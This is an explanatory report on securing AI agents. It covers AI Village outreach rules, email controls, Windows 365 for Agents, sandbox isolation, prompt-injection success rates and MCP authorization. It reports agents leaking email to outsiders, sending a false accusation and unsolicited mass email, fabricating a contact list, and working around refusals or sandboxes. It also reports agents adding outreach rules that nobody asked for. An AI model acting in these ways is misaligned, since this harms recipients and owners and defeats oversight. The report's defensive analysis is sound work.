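Sage has since added a review step. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must submit the recipient and content of a message before it contacts a person or posts on a site meant for people. Sage approves the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote first or to contact AI systems outside the project.

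This rule seems to depend on the agents' cooperation. Sage tells them to request approval, and they are prompted not to go ahead if it denies a request. Nothing in Binksmith's description suggests that Gmail would block a message Sage had not approved. The exception for replies would also still allow the kind of leak that occurred with Jarvis, where the outsider made contact first.

*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that by August 2026 the main project had 27 agents and a separate project open to the public had 11. All the agents in the main project now have the address of a help desk run by Sage. The post also reports that agents using GPT-5.6 have begun to restrict their outreach more tightly than Sage asked. One had filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other AI agents. Sage doesn't explain the change, which might come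 from the new model, the prompts or notes the agent wrote earlier. An agent that won't write to a supplier causes an organization less trouble than one that writes to everybody, but it still leaves the work undone.

AI Village has run for much longer than the Northeastern experiment, but it isn't a controlled study either. Sage changes the models, goals and rules as it goes, and publishes what it finds interesting from a record too large for its staff to read in full. There hasn't been another public complaint on the scale of Pike's, which is consistent with the new rules working but doesn't prove that they do.

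### Incoming and outgoing mail compared

An outsider chooses what an incoming email says and when it arrives, and the organization is usually the one harmed. It may lose confidential information, or the agent may change files for someone with no right to ask. The attack can also be very simple. One of the Northeastern researchers disabled Doug and Mira's mail system by sending it just over ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. Limits on attachment size and a storage warning to the owner would have been a better defence than any improvement in the model.

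An agent can also mishandle ordinary incoming mail. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to empty its inbox, archived every message at once. Binksmith adds that current agents often neglect to read their email or act on it. For the invoice agent, either behavior would leave suppliers unpaid, so someone should compare the invoices received with the payments drafted.

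Harmful outgoing mail mostly hurts its recipients and, through them, the organization's reputation. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a copy but cannot take back an accusation that dozens of people have read. Outgoing mail is still easier to control than incoming mail, because the organization decides which messages leave its mail server but has much less influence over what strangers send.

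A leak requires both an incoming request and an outgoing answer, so controls on sending can also contain some incoming attacks, as long as they cover every channel the agent can use.

### What the mailbox should be able to send

Neither experiment tested recipient allowlists, sending limits or draft-only permission, so the table's entries are inferences about what each control would have done if it had applied only to the agent's email.

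| Incident | Recipient allowlist | Sending limit | Draft-only permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Jarvis disclose mail | No effect, as they answered on Discord | No effect | No effect |
| Ash emails a false accusation | Blocks only recipients who are not on the list | Reduces the number of recipients | Prevents it if the real owner reviews drafts |
| Claude agents write to charities and journalists | Prevents it | Reduces the number of emails | Prevents it if the reviewer objects |
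| Claude Opus 4.5 thanks Rob Pike | Prevents it | Probably no effect, as it was the agent's third such email that day | Prevents it if the reviewer objects |

A recipient allowlist is a list of addresses or domains that the mail server will deliver the agent's messages to. The invoice agent's list might contain the suppliers on file and the accounts department. Someone other than the agent has to maintain it. In AI Village, o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents that it was real, and they lost eight hours as a result. An allowlist suits an agent with a fixed set of correspondents, but not one that has to find new customers.

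A sending limit restricts the number of messages or new recipients in a given period. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes an agent that sent its writer six emails within a minute. A limit slightly above the agent's normal daily volume would interrupt a burst like that and alert somebody. It would not catch a slow problem like that of Ash and Flux, who were told to respond to each other's Discord messages and kept going for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A cap on consecutive automatic replies would suit that case better.

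With draft-only permission, the agent can write a message but only a person can send it. The token should lack the scope for sending, because an instruction not to send leaves the agent able to do it. An administrator should check the exact scope, since a service may use the same one for drafting and sending. An approval step in the software that runs the agent can achieve a similar result. n8n's *Human in the loop for tools* describes this step in n8n's automation product. When the agent tries to use a tool that requires review, the workflow pauses and shows a person which tool the agent is trying to use and with what inputs. The tool runs only if the person approves.

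Reviewing every message would take time and, as with permission requests, encourage people to approve carelessly. A reasonable compromise would be to let the invoice agent send standard acknowledgements to known suppliers, but require a person to send anything that goes to a new address, includes an attachment or mentions bank details.

All these controls apply to the mailbox the organization provided. Willison first thought that Sage should disable the agents' email accounts, then realized that an agent with an open web connection could register for a free account elsewhere. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which includes an email from a sender that introduced itself as an AI agent and claimed to have set up its own mail server. Schneier does not independently confirm this, but an agent with full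 control of an internet-connected machine could set one up. An organization that restricts an agent's mailbox should therefore also restrict egress so that the workspace cannot contact other mail services.

### Saying that the sender is an AI

The email to Pike disclosed that it came from an AI. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the address belonged to AI Village, and a notice at the end stated that the recipient was dealing with an AI system whose conversations were public. Pike was still angry, largely about being thanked by a machine.

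Disclosure allowed Willison to find out who was responsible, but the name on the email also led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the project. The model's name is of little use to the recipient, so an agent's messages should name the organization that runs it and give the address of a person who can deal with a complaint.

The alternative is for agents to write from people's own accounts as though they were those people. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that appear to come from this practice, and calls them "fundamentally dishonest". A dedicated mailbox makes honest labelling easier, because nobody has to work out which messages in an employee's Sent folder she wrote herself. An attacker may also realise that the address belongs to an agent and is worth testing with hidden instructions. Limiting what the agent can do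 with incoming mail is a better response to that risk than disguising the agent.

### Confirming the owner by a second channel

For a consequential request, such as changing a supplier's bank details or deleting files, the agent or the software around it can ask the owner to confirm through a different channel. The cases suggest that this works only if the owner registers the channel in advance, the contact details don't come from the suspicious message, and the channel doesn't depend on the account that sent the message. Doug and Mira asked for confirmation on Discord after being told that someone had stolen both Andy's email and his Discord account, so they could not rely on the answer.

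An approval page in the company's identity provider would be stronger if the owner has to sign in with a second factor that a thief with her email password does not have. The page should state the exact action, because an owner who confirms only that she is present could unknowingly authorize an impostor's request. The software should then allow only that action. If the model decides whether the confirmation is good enough, an attacker can still try to persuade it.

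The organization also needs a procedure for when an owner loses her accounts. A second named person, perhaps the sponsor or an administrator, could suspend the agent while she recovers them. Anyone on a short list should be able to request a suspension without much proof, because a false alarm wastes only a few hours of work. Restoring the agent or naming a new owner requires stronger evidence, and a person should make that decision outside the agent's mailbox and chat channels.

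## Windows 365 for Agents and the virtual desktop

Some suppliers post their invoices on a website instead of emailing them, so a clerk has to sign in, find the right month and download a file. If the website has no API, an agent cannot collect the invoice with just a mailbox and a set of narrowly scoped tokens. It has to use the website as the clerk does.

Mukherjee (2026) explains in *Unlocking Secure Agentic Productivity with Windows 365 for Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that a lot of important work still happens in older programs and internal websites with incomplete or missing APIs. Even a program with an API may show a warning or an approval step only on the screen, where an agent using the API would miss it.

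A computer-using agent works in a loop. Its software takes a screenshot, the model chooses the next step, and the software sends the matching click or keystrokes. Another screenshot then shows the model what changed. The agent reads whatever is on the screen, including text that an outsider wrote.

Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a Cloud PC, a virtual desktop that runs on Microsoft's servers. An employee could instead run the agent on her own computer, where it would have access to her files and logged-in browser.

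### One session on a Cloud PC

Suppose the invoice agent has to visit a supplier's website every morning. An administrator creates a pool of identical Cloud PCs, choosing their region, their number and the image, which is the copy of Windows and other software that each machine starts with. She then uses Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to decide which agents may use the pool. The agent borrows a machine from the pool for each task rather than having its own.

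The agent's software requests a machine and may wait up to 30 seconds for it. The request also determines whose identity the session uses, which is a person's by default. According to Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*, the software gets an agent session only if it supplies both a token for the agent and the ID of the agent's user account, and the customer has to contact Microsoft to set this up. If the software supplies neither, the session runs under a system account with no Entra user attached. Although Microsoft says elsewhere that agents never reuse or impersonate people's credentials, a company that buys an agent from another vendor should check which kind of session it requests.

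In an agent session, the agent signs in with its own Entra user account. Entra ties the tokens it issues to that Cloud PC, so stolen tokens don't work on another computer. The company can also use a conditional access rule to admit the agent only from a machine that meets the company's security settings. According to a Microsoft page written during the product's preview, single sign-on then gives the agent access to the company's applications and data. But Microsoft's general guidance on agents' accounts rules out single sign-on to web applications, so a company should test its applications before relying on it.

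The agent can then move the mouse, type, take screenshots, control a browser and run commands. Microsoft says the platform restricts commands to an allowlist, protects system processes and records what happens. The customer's Intune settings apply to Windows and the Edge browser. The customer can also use Microsoft Defender to look for threats on the machine and Purview to monitor how the agent handles sensitive data.

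A person can watch the session live and, if the company has made the viewer interactive, take over the mouse and keyboard. The system grants every request for control, so whoever asked most recently has it. The company should therefore be careful about who can open the viewer, because anyone who takes control can use everything the agent is signed in to. Their clicks go through the agent's session, so the supplier's website would presumably record them as the agent's.

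Microsoft recommends having a person present for sensitive or regulated work and for tasks that require a decision, and letting agents do repetitive, low-risk tasks unattended. Many jobs include both kinds of work. The invoice agent, for example, could collect the files alone, then wait for a clerk before doing anything that affects a payment.

The session ends when the agent reports that it has finished, when a policy stops it, or after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions have no maximum length, so a waiting agent can keep its machine for days by sending a trivial request, such as asking for the screen size, at least every half hour.

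When the session ends, the Cloud PC returns to its original state. Microsoft says this destroys all credentials and tokens on it. Unsaved work is lost too, so the agent has to save its progress to outside storage as it goes. The audit logs, files the agent saved elsewhere and changes it made in other systems all remain. A reset would erase the downloaded invoice but leave a wrong payment draft in the finance system.

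### Availability and price

Microsoft made Windows 365 for Agents generally available in the first week of June, after a public preview limited to the United States (Microsoft, 2026). Preview customers needed licences for Agent 365 and Intune, as well as an Azure subscription. By November, companies could use the Cloud PCs with agents built in Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026). Access to applications on a company's own servers was in preview, and support for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, was due to enter preview early in 2027.

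Microsoft's product page, *Windows 365 for Agents*, lists a US price of $0.40 for each hour an agent uses a machine. A machine that is always available costs another $5 a month. These prices are $0.52 and $6.50 in most of Europe, and $0.80 and $10 in South America. Microsoft charges separately for the agent itself. New customers get 50 free hours for agents that run on their own.

In the United States, an invoice agent that works for two hours on each of 22 days would cost $17.60 a month, or $22.60 with an always-available machine. An agent that kept one machine busy for a whole 30-day month would cost $288 in hourly charges. Companies are unlikely to decide whether to use a separate desktop based on price, but a stuck agent that keeps renewing its session could add noticeably to the bill.

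### A logged-in browser is a credential

When someone signs in to a website, the site usually gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the account's owner. A logged-in session is therefore a credential, and it usually grants all of the account's permissions.

OAuth scopes do not limit what an agent can do by clicking in a signed-in browser. Suppose an agent's token permits only reading invoices. If the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details through the finance system's API, the API should reject the request. If the agent instead clicks "Save" in a browser where a clerk has signed in, the website checks only whether the clerk may change bank details. Some websites ask for a password or code again before a sensitive change, which helps as long as the agent cannot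 supply it.

Tying tokens to one Cloud PC does not solve this either, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction does so on that Cloud PC, where the tokens are valid.

Letting a person sign in for the agent can make the problem worse. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* reports that a person can take control of the session to enter credentials and then hand it back. The agent never needs to hold her password, but it gets a browser signed in as her and can do whatever she can do on that website until the session ends.

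Three measures can restore the limits that scopes would have provided. The company can give the agent its own account on each website, with the lowest role that lets the agent do its job. It can give the agent a fresh browser profile, which starts without anyone's cookies or saved passwords. It can also restrict the agent's outbound traffic to an allowlist of the websites the agent needs.

Suppose the clerk's everyday browser is signed in to four websites. Her accounts permit 30 actions in the finance system, 12 on the supplier's website, 8 in payroll and 10 at the bank. An agent working in that browser has a reach of 60 actions. If it uses a fresh profile and the clerk signs in only to the finance system and the supplier's website, its reach falls to 42. If the agent instead has its own accounts on those two sites, permitting 3 actions in the finance system and 2 on the supplier's website,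 its reach is 5.

An allowlist of those two websites would not reduce the number further, but it would stop the agent from uploading invoices to an unknown website.

Microsoft's Global Secure Access routes an agent's internet traffic through filters. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents*, a blog post about the product's security, says that administrators can filter by type of content or by web address. Microsoft offers similar filters for Copilot Studio agents, including filters for known threats and for files. Blocking known dangerous websites leaves the rest of the internet open, so a company whose agent has a narrow task should block everything and then allow only what the agent needs. The allowed entries should be specific, because if the list permits all of a popular file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload files to it.

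Some suppliers offer only one kind of account, with full powers. The company could then have a person handle that supplier's website, or filter what the browser sends to it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a research system called ceLLMate that does this filtering. A click changes something on a website only if the browser sends a request to the website's servers, so ceLLMate applies its rules to those requests rather than to clicks. A rule against changing bank details would hold whichever button the agent pressed, but somebody has to work out which requests change them.

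### How often agents obey planted instructions

Published success rates for injection attacks vary widely, mostly because the tests differ. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use browsers, cites two sets of results close to the invoice agent's situation. In one test, where the attacker could try many versions of an instruction, attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 49.36% against its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. In the other, the average success rate across six models was 25%, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Instructions planted in buttons were up to 3.5 times as effective as those in links, which matters for the invoice agent because it has to press buttons to do its work.

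Two broader tests mix computer use with other kinds of work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. The concealment requirement made it harder for attackers to succeed, but they had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger writing an invoice could not.

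*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested agents without added defences. According to a language model used as a judge, 19.6% of the attacks compromised the agent, while a simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. The judge's figure was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so a company can't assume that a more capable model is safer. The competition's organizers similarly found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

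The fall from 49.36% to 1.29% is a large improvement, but even a low rate matters when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, there is a 39% chance that the agent will obey at least one of 100 poisoned invoices. At 8.5%, ten invoices give a 59% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists an instruction once may resist it every time, so these figures are only a rough guide.

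Added safeguards should lower the rates. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that Defender protects against prompt injection in real time, but does not report how many attacks get through.

### What each kind of isolation shares with its host

Isolation keeps a deceived agent from reaching other files and programs. How well it works depends on what the agent's environment still shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

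A folder sandbox runs the agent as an ordinary program on the user's computer but restricts which files it can open. A container gives the agent its own files and programs but still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer's resources among the virtual machines running on it. A remote desktop gives access to a machine somewhere else, so its protection depends partly on what kind of machine that is.

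| Environment | What it shares | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Folder sandbox | The user's operating system, and often her desktop and clipboard | Damage to the permitted folders; gaps in the sandbox's rules; flaws in the operating system |
| Container | The host's kernel, and any folders the administrator connects | Damage to connected folders; flaws in the kernel or the container software |
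| Virtual machine | The physical computer and its hypervisor | Flaws in the hypervisor; files passed through a shared folder or clipboard |
| Remote desktop | Little of the user's computer, unless the connection shares her clipboard or drives; sometimes the server's operating system with other users | Anything passed through the connection; damage to other users' work on a shared server |

Containers can fail. Rashidi points to a flaw in runc, a program many container systems use, that let a specially made container reach the host's files until developers fixed it. Rashidi also cites a test in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of weakness in their containers.

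Restrictions on commands are weaker still when they list what is forbidden. One study in Rashidi's survey tested whether it was possible to bypass 1,709 such lists from public code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted commands, like the one on the Cloud PCs, is a better starting point because it also blocks commands that nobody thought of.

Another Microsoft product, Microsoft Execution Containers, isolates agents on the user's own computer. It can restrict a program's access to files and the network, or run the agent in a separate Windows session with its own account, desktop and clipboard. In June, Microsoft said that the first release would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, which would not suit an agent that has to click. HotHardware's *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* reports that the product became generally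 available in October. For sensitive data or untrusted code, Microsoft planned to add small virtual machines, partly because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

A folder sandbox may be enough for an agent that only edits documents in one folder. An agent that opens strangers' files or runs downloaded code should have a virtual machine, preferably one with no connection to an employee's clipboard or drives.

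However, even perfect isolation of files does not limit what an agent can do over the network with a valid credential. If PocketOS had run its coding agent in a virtual machine and left the same Railway token inside, the agent could still have deleted the database. The virtual machines in *Agents of Chaos* also did not prevent the agents from disclosing email. A company should therefore decide on the agent's accounts and outbound network access first, and choose the type of isolation separately.

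Before the agent starts work, an administrator should also test the egress limits by trying to reach a few forbidden destinations from inside the workspace, including internal systems such as payroll. In 2026, AI laboratories found that test environments they had believed to be isolated could reach real systems. The administrator should confirm that the blocked attempts appear in the log, and repeat the test whenever the image or the network rules change.

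### A machine that resets or one that persists

Resetting the machine after each task removes any cookies, passwords and malicious software the agent has picked up. It also keeps a mistake in one task, such as changing a setting or deleting a program, from affecting the next. When several agents share a pool of machines, the reset prevents them from seeing each other's files.

Without a persistent machine, the agent has to get its files from outside storage and sign in to every website again. If the supplier's website sends a code to a clerk's phone at each sign-in, the clerk has to help every morning. A persistent machine could keep the agent signed in, but a thief could also use that session, or a planted instruction could lead the agent to misuse it.

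Some jobs need a persistent machine, such as those that depend on an old program that takes hours to install and configure. In November, Microsoft was offering persistent Cloud PCs for agents in a private preview and recommended them for long-running automation. Employees' ordinary Cloud PCs are already persistent.

A reset also does not remove instructions planted in an agent's notes if the agent reloads those notes from outside storage. In *Agents of Chaos*, a new machine would not have stopped Ash from following the outsider's "constitution", because the link to it was in Ash's memory. A reset can also erase evidence that an investigator needs, so the company should send logs elsewhere while the session is still running.

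For the invoice agent, a machine that resets seems better. The company can keep invoices and progress notes in a folder outside the machine, and let the agent write to the notes but not to its own instructions. If the company must use a persistent machine, an administrator can rebuild it from a clean image on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and sign the agent out of websites between jobs. Restoring an earlier state may also become quick enough to do often. Rashidi describes a research system that saves only the differences between states and can return to an earlier one within milliseconds.

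The protection a reset gives also depends on how often it happens. Because Microsoft sets no maximum session length, an agent that renews its session every half hour could work for a week on a machine that is supposed to be disposable. A company that wants a daily reset has to end the session itself each day.

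## The Model Context Protocol and approved integrations

When a system has an API, a company can connect the agent to it, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), instead of giving the agent a virtual desktop. A finance software company can write one MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. The company running the agent still has to decide which servers to approve and how the agent proves to each server that it has permission to act.

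### Local and remote servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. An application that uses a language model, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers. When the invoice agent connects to the finance system's server, the client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, and the application passes these to the model. If the model calls the tool for drafting a payment, the client sends the call to the server, which makes the request to the finance system and returns the result.

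A local server runs on the agent's machine. The application starts it and exchanges messages with it directly, so nobody signs in over a network, but the server usually still needs a credential for the system it connects to. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, local servers are supposed to take credentials from their environment. This usually means environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that these values often come from a configuration file that the application manages, a pattern it saw in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

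An agent that can read files on the machine may therefore be able to read the key and do anything the key permits. Other servers on the machine are also a risk. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a code-formatting server that searches nearby folders for configuration files and extracts the passwords in them. In another scenario, a tool that prints environment variables reveals keys for OpenAI, AWS and a database.

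A remote server runs on another machine, and the client contacts it over the web. The server must identify the caller, and the specification provides OAuth for this. The agent's machine then holds only a token for the MCP server, while any credential for the finance system stays with the server's operator. This keeps the more powerful credential away from the agent, but an intruder who breaks into the operator's systems could steal many customers' credentials at once, as happened with Drift.

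### How public servers handle credentials

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report from the security company Astrix, examines how open-source MCP servers get their credentials. Astrix used a language model to classify the README files (the instructions that developers publish with their code) of 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, which tend to stay valid for a long time, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers using API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

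The report's title refers to 5,200 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real one, which leaves roughly 3,600. The model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown" although their instructions mentioned credentials, so the shares for static keys and OAuth could both be higher. A README shows what the developer suggests, and a careful company may store its key differently. Astrix sells credential management, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

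Along with the report, Astrix released a free tool that fetches a key from a vault when the server starts and puts it in the server's environment variables. The key no longer has to be in a file, but a tool that prints the server's environment would still reveal it. Replacing keys regularly would help, but many organizations don't do it. According to *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by the security company GitGuardian, 64% of the valid secrets from 2022 still worked in 2026.

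Two later studies tested servers running on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 answered as MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers.

| Study | What it examined | No login | Static key or token | OAuth |
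|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Instructions for open-source servers | Not measured | 53% | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| *Exposed by Design*, August 2026 | 414 live servers | Not given separately | Not given separately | 8.2% |

Many of the servers in the Astrix study run locally, where the specification doesn't expect a client to sign in with OAuth, so the low OAuth figure is less alarming than it looks. A remote server without a login is harder to excuse. Most of the open servers that Zhou's team looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anybody who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. *Exposed by Design* found 687 command-execution tools on servers that required no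 credential. Some of the static tokens it examined were predictable or empty, which gave no more protection than having no token.

### Authorization from March 2025 to July 2026

The first version of MCP set no authentication requirements for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the protocol's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. Four revisions have since built up an authorization procedure, but the specification still makes it optional.

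The revision of 26 March 2025 gave developers a standard way to let users sign in. Its change log lists a new authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth 2.1 is a draft update of OAuth that includes later security advice. The revision also recommended dynamic client registration, in which an unknown client sends its details to an authorization server and automatically receives an ID. Without this, someone would have to register every agent application with every service by hand.

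Under that design, MCP servers could also end up signing users in and issuing tokens, which most companies already have a separate system to do. The revision of 18 June 2025 moved this work to a dedicated authorization server, according to a summary by the OAuth specialist Aaron Parecki (2025). The MCP server then only had to check tokens and tell clients where to find its authorization server. To help prevent a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another service, the same revision required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, using what OAuth calls a resource indicator (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

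The revision of 25 November 2025 dealt with clients and services that have no earlier relationship. With dynamic registration, a service has only the client's own description to rely on. The Model Context Protocol proposal for an alternative uses a web address as the client's ID. The authorization server downloads a short file describing the client, called a Client ID Metadata Document, from that address, so whoever controls the website controls the description. The revision also let a client start with a few scopes and ask for more later (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

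The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, addresses the risk that a client confuses one authorization server with another. An agent with ten connections may deal with ten authorization servers run by different organizations. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how these relationships can cross several systems and companies. An attacker who runs one of the servers may be able to trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Authorization servers should now include their own name in the reply that carries the code, and the client must check that name. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never reuse them at another, according to the change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

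The check on names still has a gap because authorization servers don't have to include their name in replies. A client can accept a reply without one unless the server has announced that it always sends it. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* advises developers to treat the name as mandatory now, since a future revision is due to require it.

Companies will use a mix of protocol revisions for some time. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across its products. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it working for now, and promises at least twelve months' notice before deprecated features are removed. Administrators should therefore ask which revision each side supports when approving an integration.

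### One connection under the current revision

Suppose the clerk connects the invoice agent to the finance system's remote MCP server. The basic grant works like the one for the invoice folder, but MCP adds steps because the agent and the server may never have dealt with each other before:

1. The agent's client sends the finance server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that lists its authorization servers. The refusal should also state which scopes the client needs, such as reading supplier records.
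2. The client chooses an authorization server from the list and downloads its details, which include its name, called the issuer. The client rejects the details if the issuer differs from the one it was looking up. It keeps the name for step 6.
3. The client identifies itself. If the company has registered it in advance, the client uses that ID. If not, it gives the address of its metadata document, which the authorization server downloads.
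4. The client makes up a random secret, *v*, and calculates *H(v)*, where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server with *H(v)*, the scopes it wants and the resource indicator, which is the finance server's web address.
5. The clerk signs in and consents. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a code and, preferably, the issuer's name.
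6. The client compares that name with the one from step 2 and stops if they differ.
7. The client sends the authorization server the code, the secret *v* and the resource indicator again. The authorization server calculates *H(v)* and issues an access token if the result matches what it received in step 4.
8. The client attaches the token to each request. The finance server checks that the token names it as the intended recipient, known as the audience, and that the scopes cover the request.

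The issuer checks in step 2 come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). If an attacker's website hosts a file presented as the description of an honest authorization server, the file would fail these checks because its address belongs to the attacker.

Steps 4 and 7 prove that the client redeeming the code is the one that requested it. Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 doesn't have *v* and can't work it out from *H(v)*. This method is OAuth's Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to refuse any authorization server that doesn't support it. PKCE is especially useful for agents on people's own computers, where the client can't safely store a permanent secret.

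Identifying the client in step 3 is less reliable on a person's own computer. A desktop client often receives the code at a local address, and another program on the computer could use the same address and give the real client's ID. The authorization server can learn from the document who the client claims to be, but not which program will receive the code. The specification recommends that the consent screen warn the user in such cases, but the warning only helps if she reads it.

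The client always sends the resource indicator, but an authorization server that doesn't support it may ignore it and issue a token without an audience the finance server can recognize. The finance server must then refuse the token. A developer may be tempted to remove the audience check to make the connection work, so a company should test that the finance server refuses a token issued for a different server.

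At first the agent can only read supplier records. When it tries to draft a payment, the finance server rejects the request and names the missing scope. The client then asks the authorization server for the scopes it requested before plus those the new request requires, and the clerk decides whether to approve them. Asking only for the newly required scopes could give the agent a token that lets it draft payments but no longer read supplier records.

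This fits least privilege better than requesting every permission at the start, but *G* can only grow. An agent that once needed to export the whole supplier list may keep that permission for as long as its grant lasts. To narrow *G*, the company would have to revoke the grant and start over. The first request can also be broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the exchange doesn't enforce this.

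When an agent works at night under its own identity, no user is there to consent to more access. If its request is refused for lack of scope, the specification lets its client either ask for more scope or abandon the request. Abandoning it is safer, but the company should then send the refusal to a person and keep other credentials out of the workspace, in case the agent looks for a way around the refusal, as the agents in the Cornell study did.

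### A token for the wrong server

Suppose the company's authorization server issues tokens for the finance server and for a currency converter run by a small vendor. The clerk connects the agent to both, and the vendor's server receives the converter's token whenever the agent converts an amount. If the finance server accepted any valid token from the same authorization server, a dishonest employee at the vendor could send it that token and read supplier records as the clerk. Different scopes might not prevent this, because both servers could use a scope called "read". The finance server has to refuse the token because the token's audience is the converter.

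The finance server also needs invoices from the document store. It should get its own token from the document store's authorization server, because the specification forbids forwarding the token that the agent sent. If the finance server forwarded that token, the document store would have to accept a token issued for another server, which would remove the protection the finance server just relied on. The document store would also have trouble distinguishing the agent's requests from the finance server's.

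An MCP server for the file-sharing software Nextcloud had this flaw. Its design note, *ADR-005*, says the server passed tokens meant for itself directly to Nextcloud, and plans two fixes. By default, each token would name both systems as its audience. The alternative is to exchange the agent's token for a separate Nextcloud token. Exchanging looks safer, because a thief who steals a token with both audiences from the MCP server could also use it directly on Nextcloud.

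Consent is also a problem for MCP servers that connect an agent to another service. The outside service may identify the MCP server by a single client ID and have a record that the clerk has approved it. An attacker who registers a new client with the MCP server might then benefit from her earlier approval. The specification therefore requires the MCP server to get her consent for each newly registered client before sending her to the outside service. The problem could affect many deployments, since 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested connected to an outside service in this way.

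All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The team found 325 flaws, including problems with dynamic registration on 96.6% of the servers, and many could expose data or let an attacker take over an account. The sample probably contains too many weak servers, because the team tested only those that let unknown clients register and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. The tests also came before the July revision, but most of the rules they covered were already in the specification, so publishing better rules will not be enough by itself.

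### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the standard procedure, each employee approves each server. Administrators may not know which servers employees have connected, and an employee can accidentally link a personal account to a work tool. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves this approval to the organization's identity provider. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) dates the extension's stable release to June 2026.

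The Model Context Protocol announcement describes how it works. With the finance server as the example, the steps are:

1. An administrator enables the finance server in the identity provider and chooses which groups or roles may use it.
2. The clerk signs in to the agent's application through the company's usual single sign-on. The application receives proof of who she is.
3. The application presents that proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance server. The identity provider checks the company's rules.
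4. If the rules allow it, the identity provider issues a signed statement addressed to the finance server's authorization server. Its full name is Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, usually shortened to ID-JAG.
5. The application exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token. The clerk never sees a separate consent screen.

The finance server accepts only the access token from step 5, so the signed statement cannot open the finance system by itself. Archestra, which makes software for managing MCP connections, warns that developers easily confuse the statement with that token and with the proof of identity from step 2.

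Administrators can approve or withdraw a server for a whole department in one place, apply conditional access rules, and see the decisions in a single log. According to a post from the Agentic AI Foundation, they can also map scopes in the identity provider, so approval doesn't have to mean full access. If the clerk moves to marketing, removing her from the accounts group should stop the identity provider from issuing statements for the finance server.

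The finance server's authorization server still decides whether to trust the identity provider and what access token to issue. Atlassian, whose products support the extension, emphasizes that the service keeps this control. The service therefore determines how long an existing token keeps working after the clerk changes departments, so administrators should ask each service about token lifetimes and emergency revocation. The identity provider's approval also won't necessarily remove permissions that the clerk's account has in the finance system, such as the ability to change bank details.

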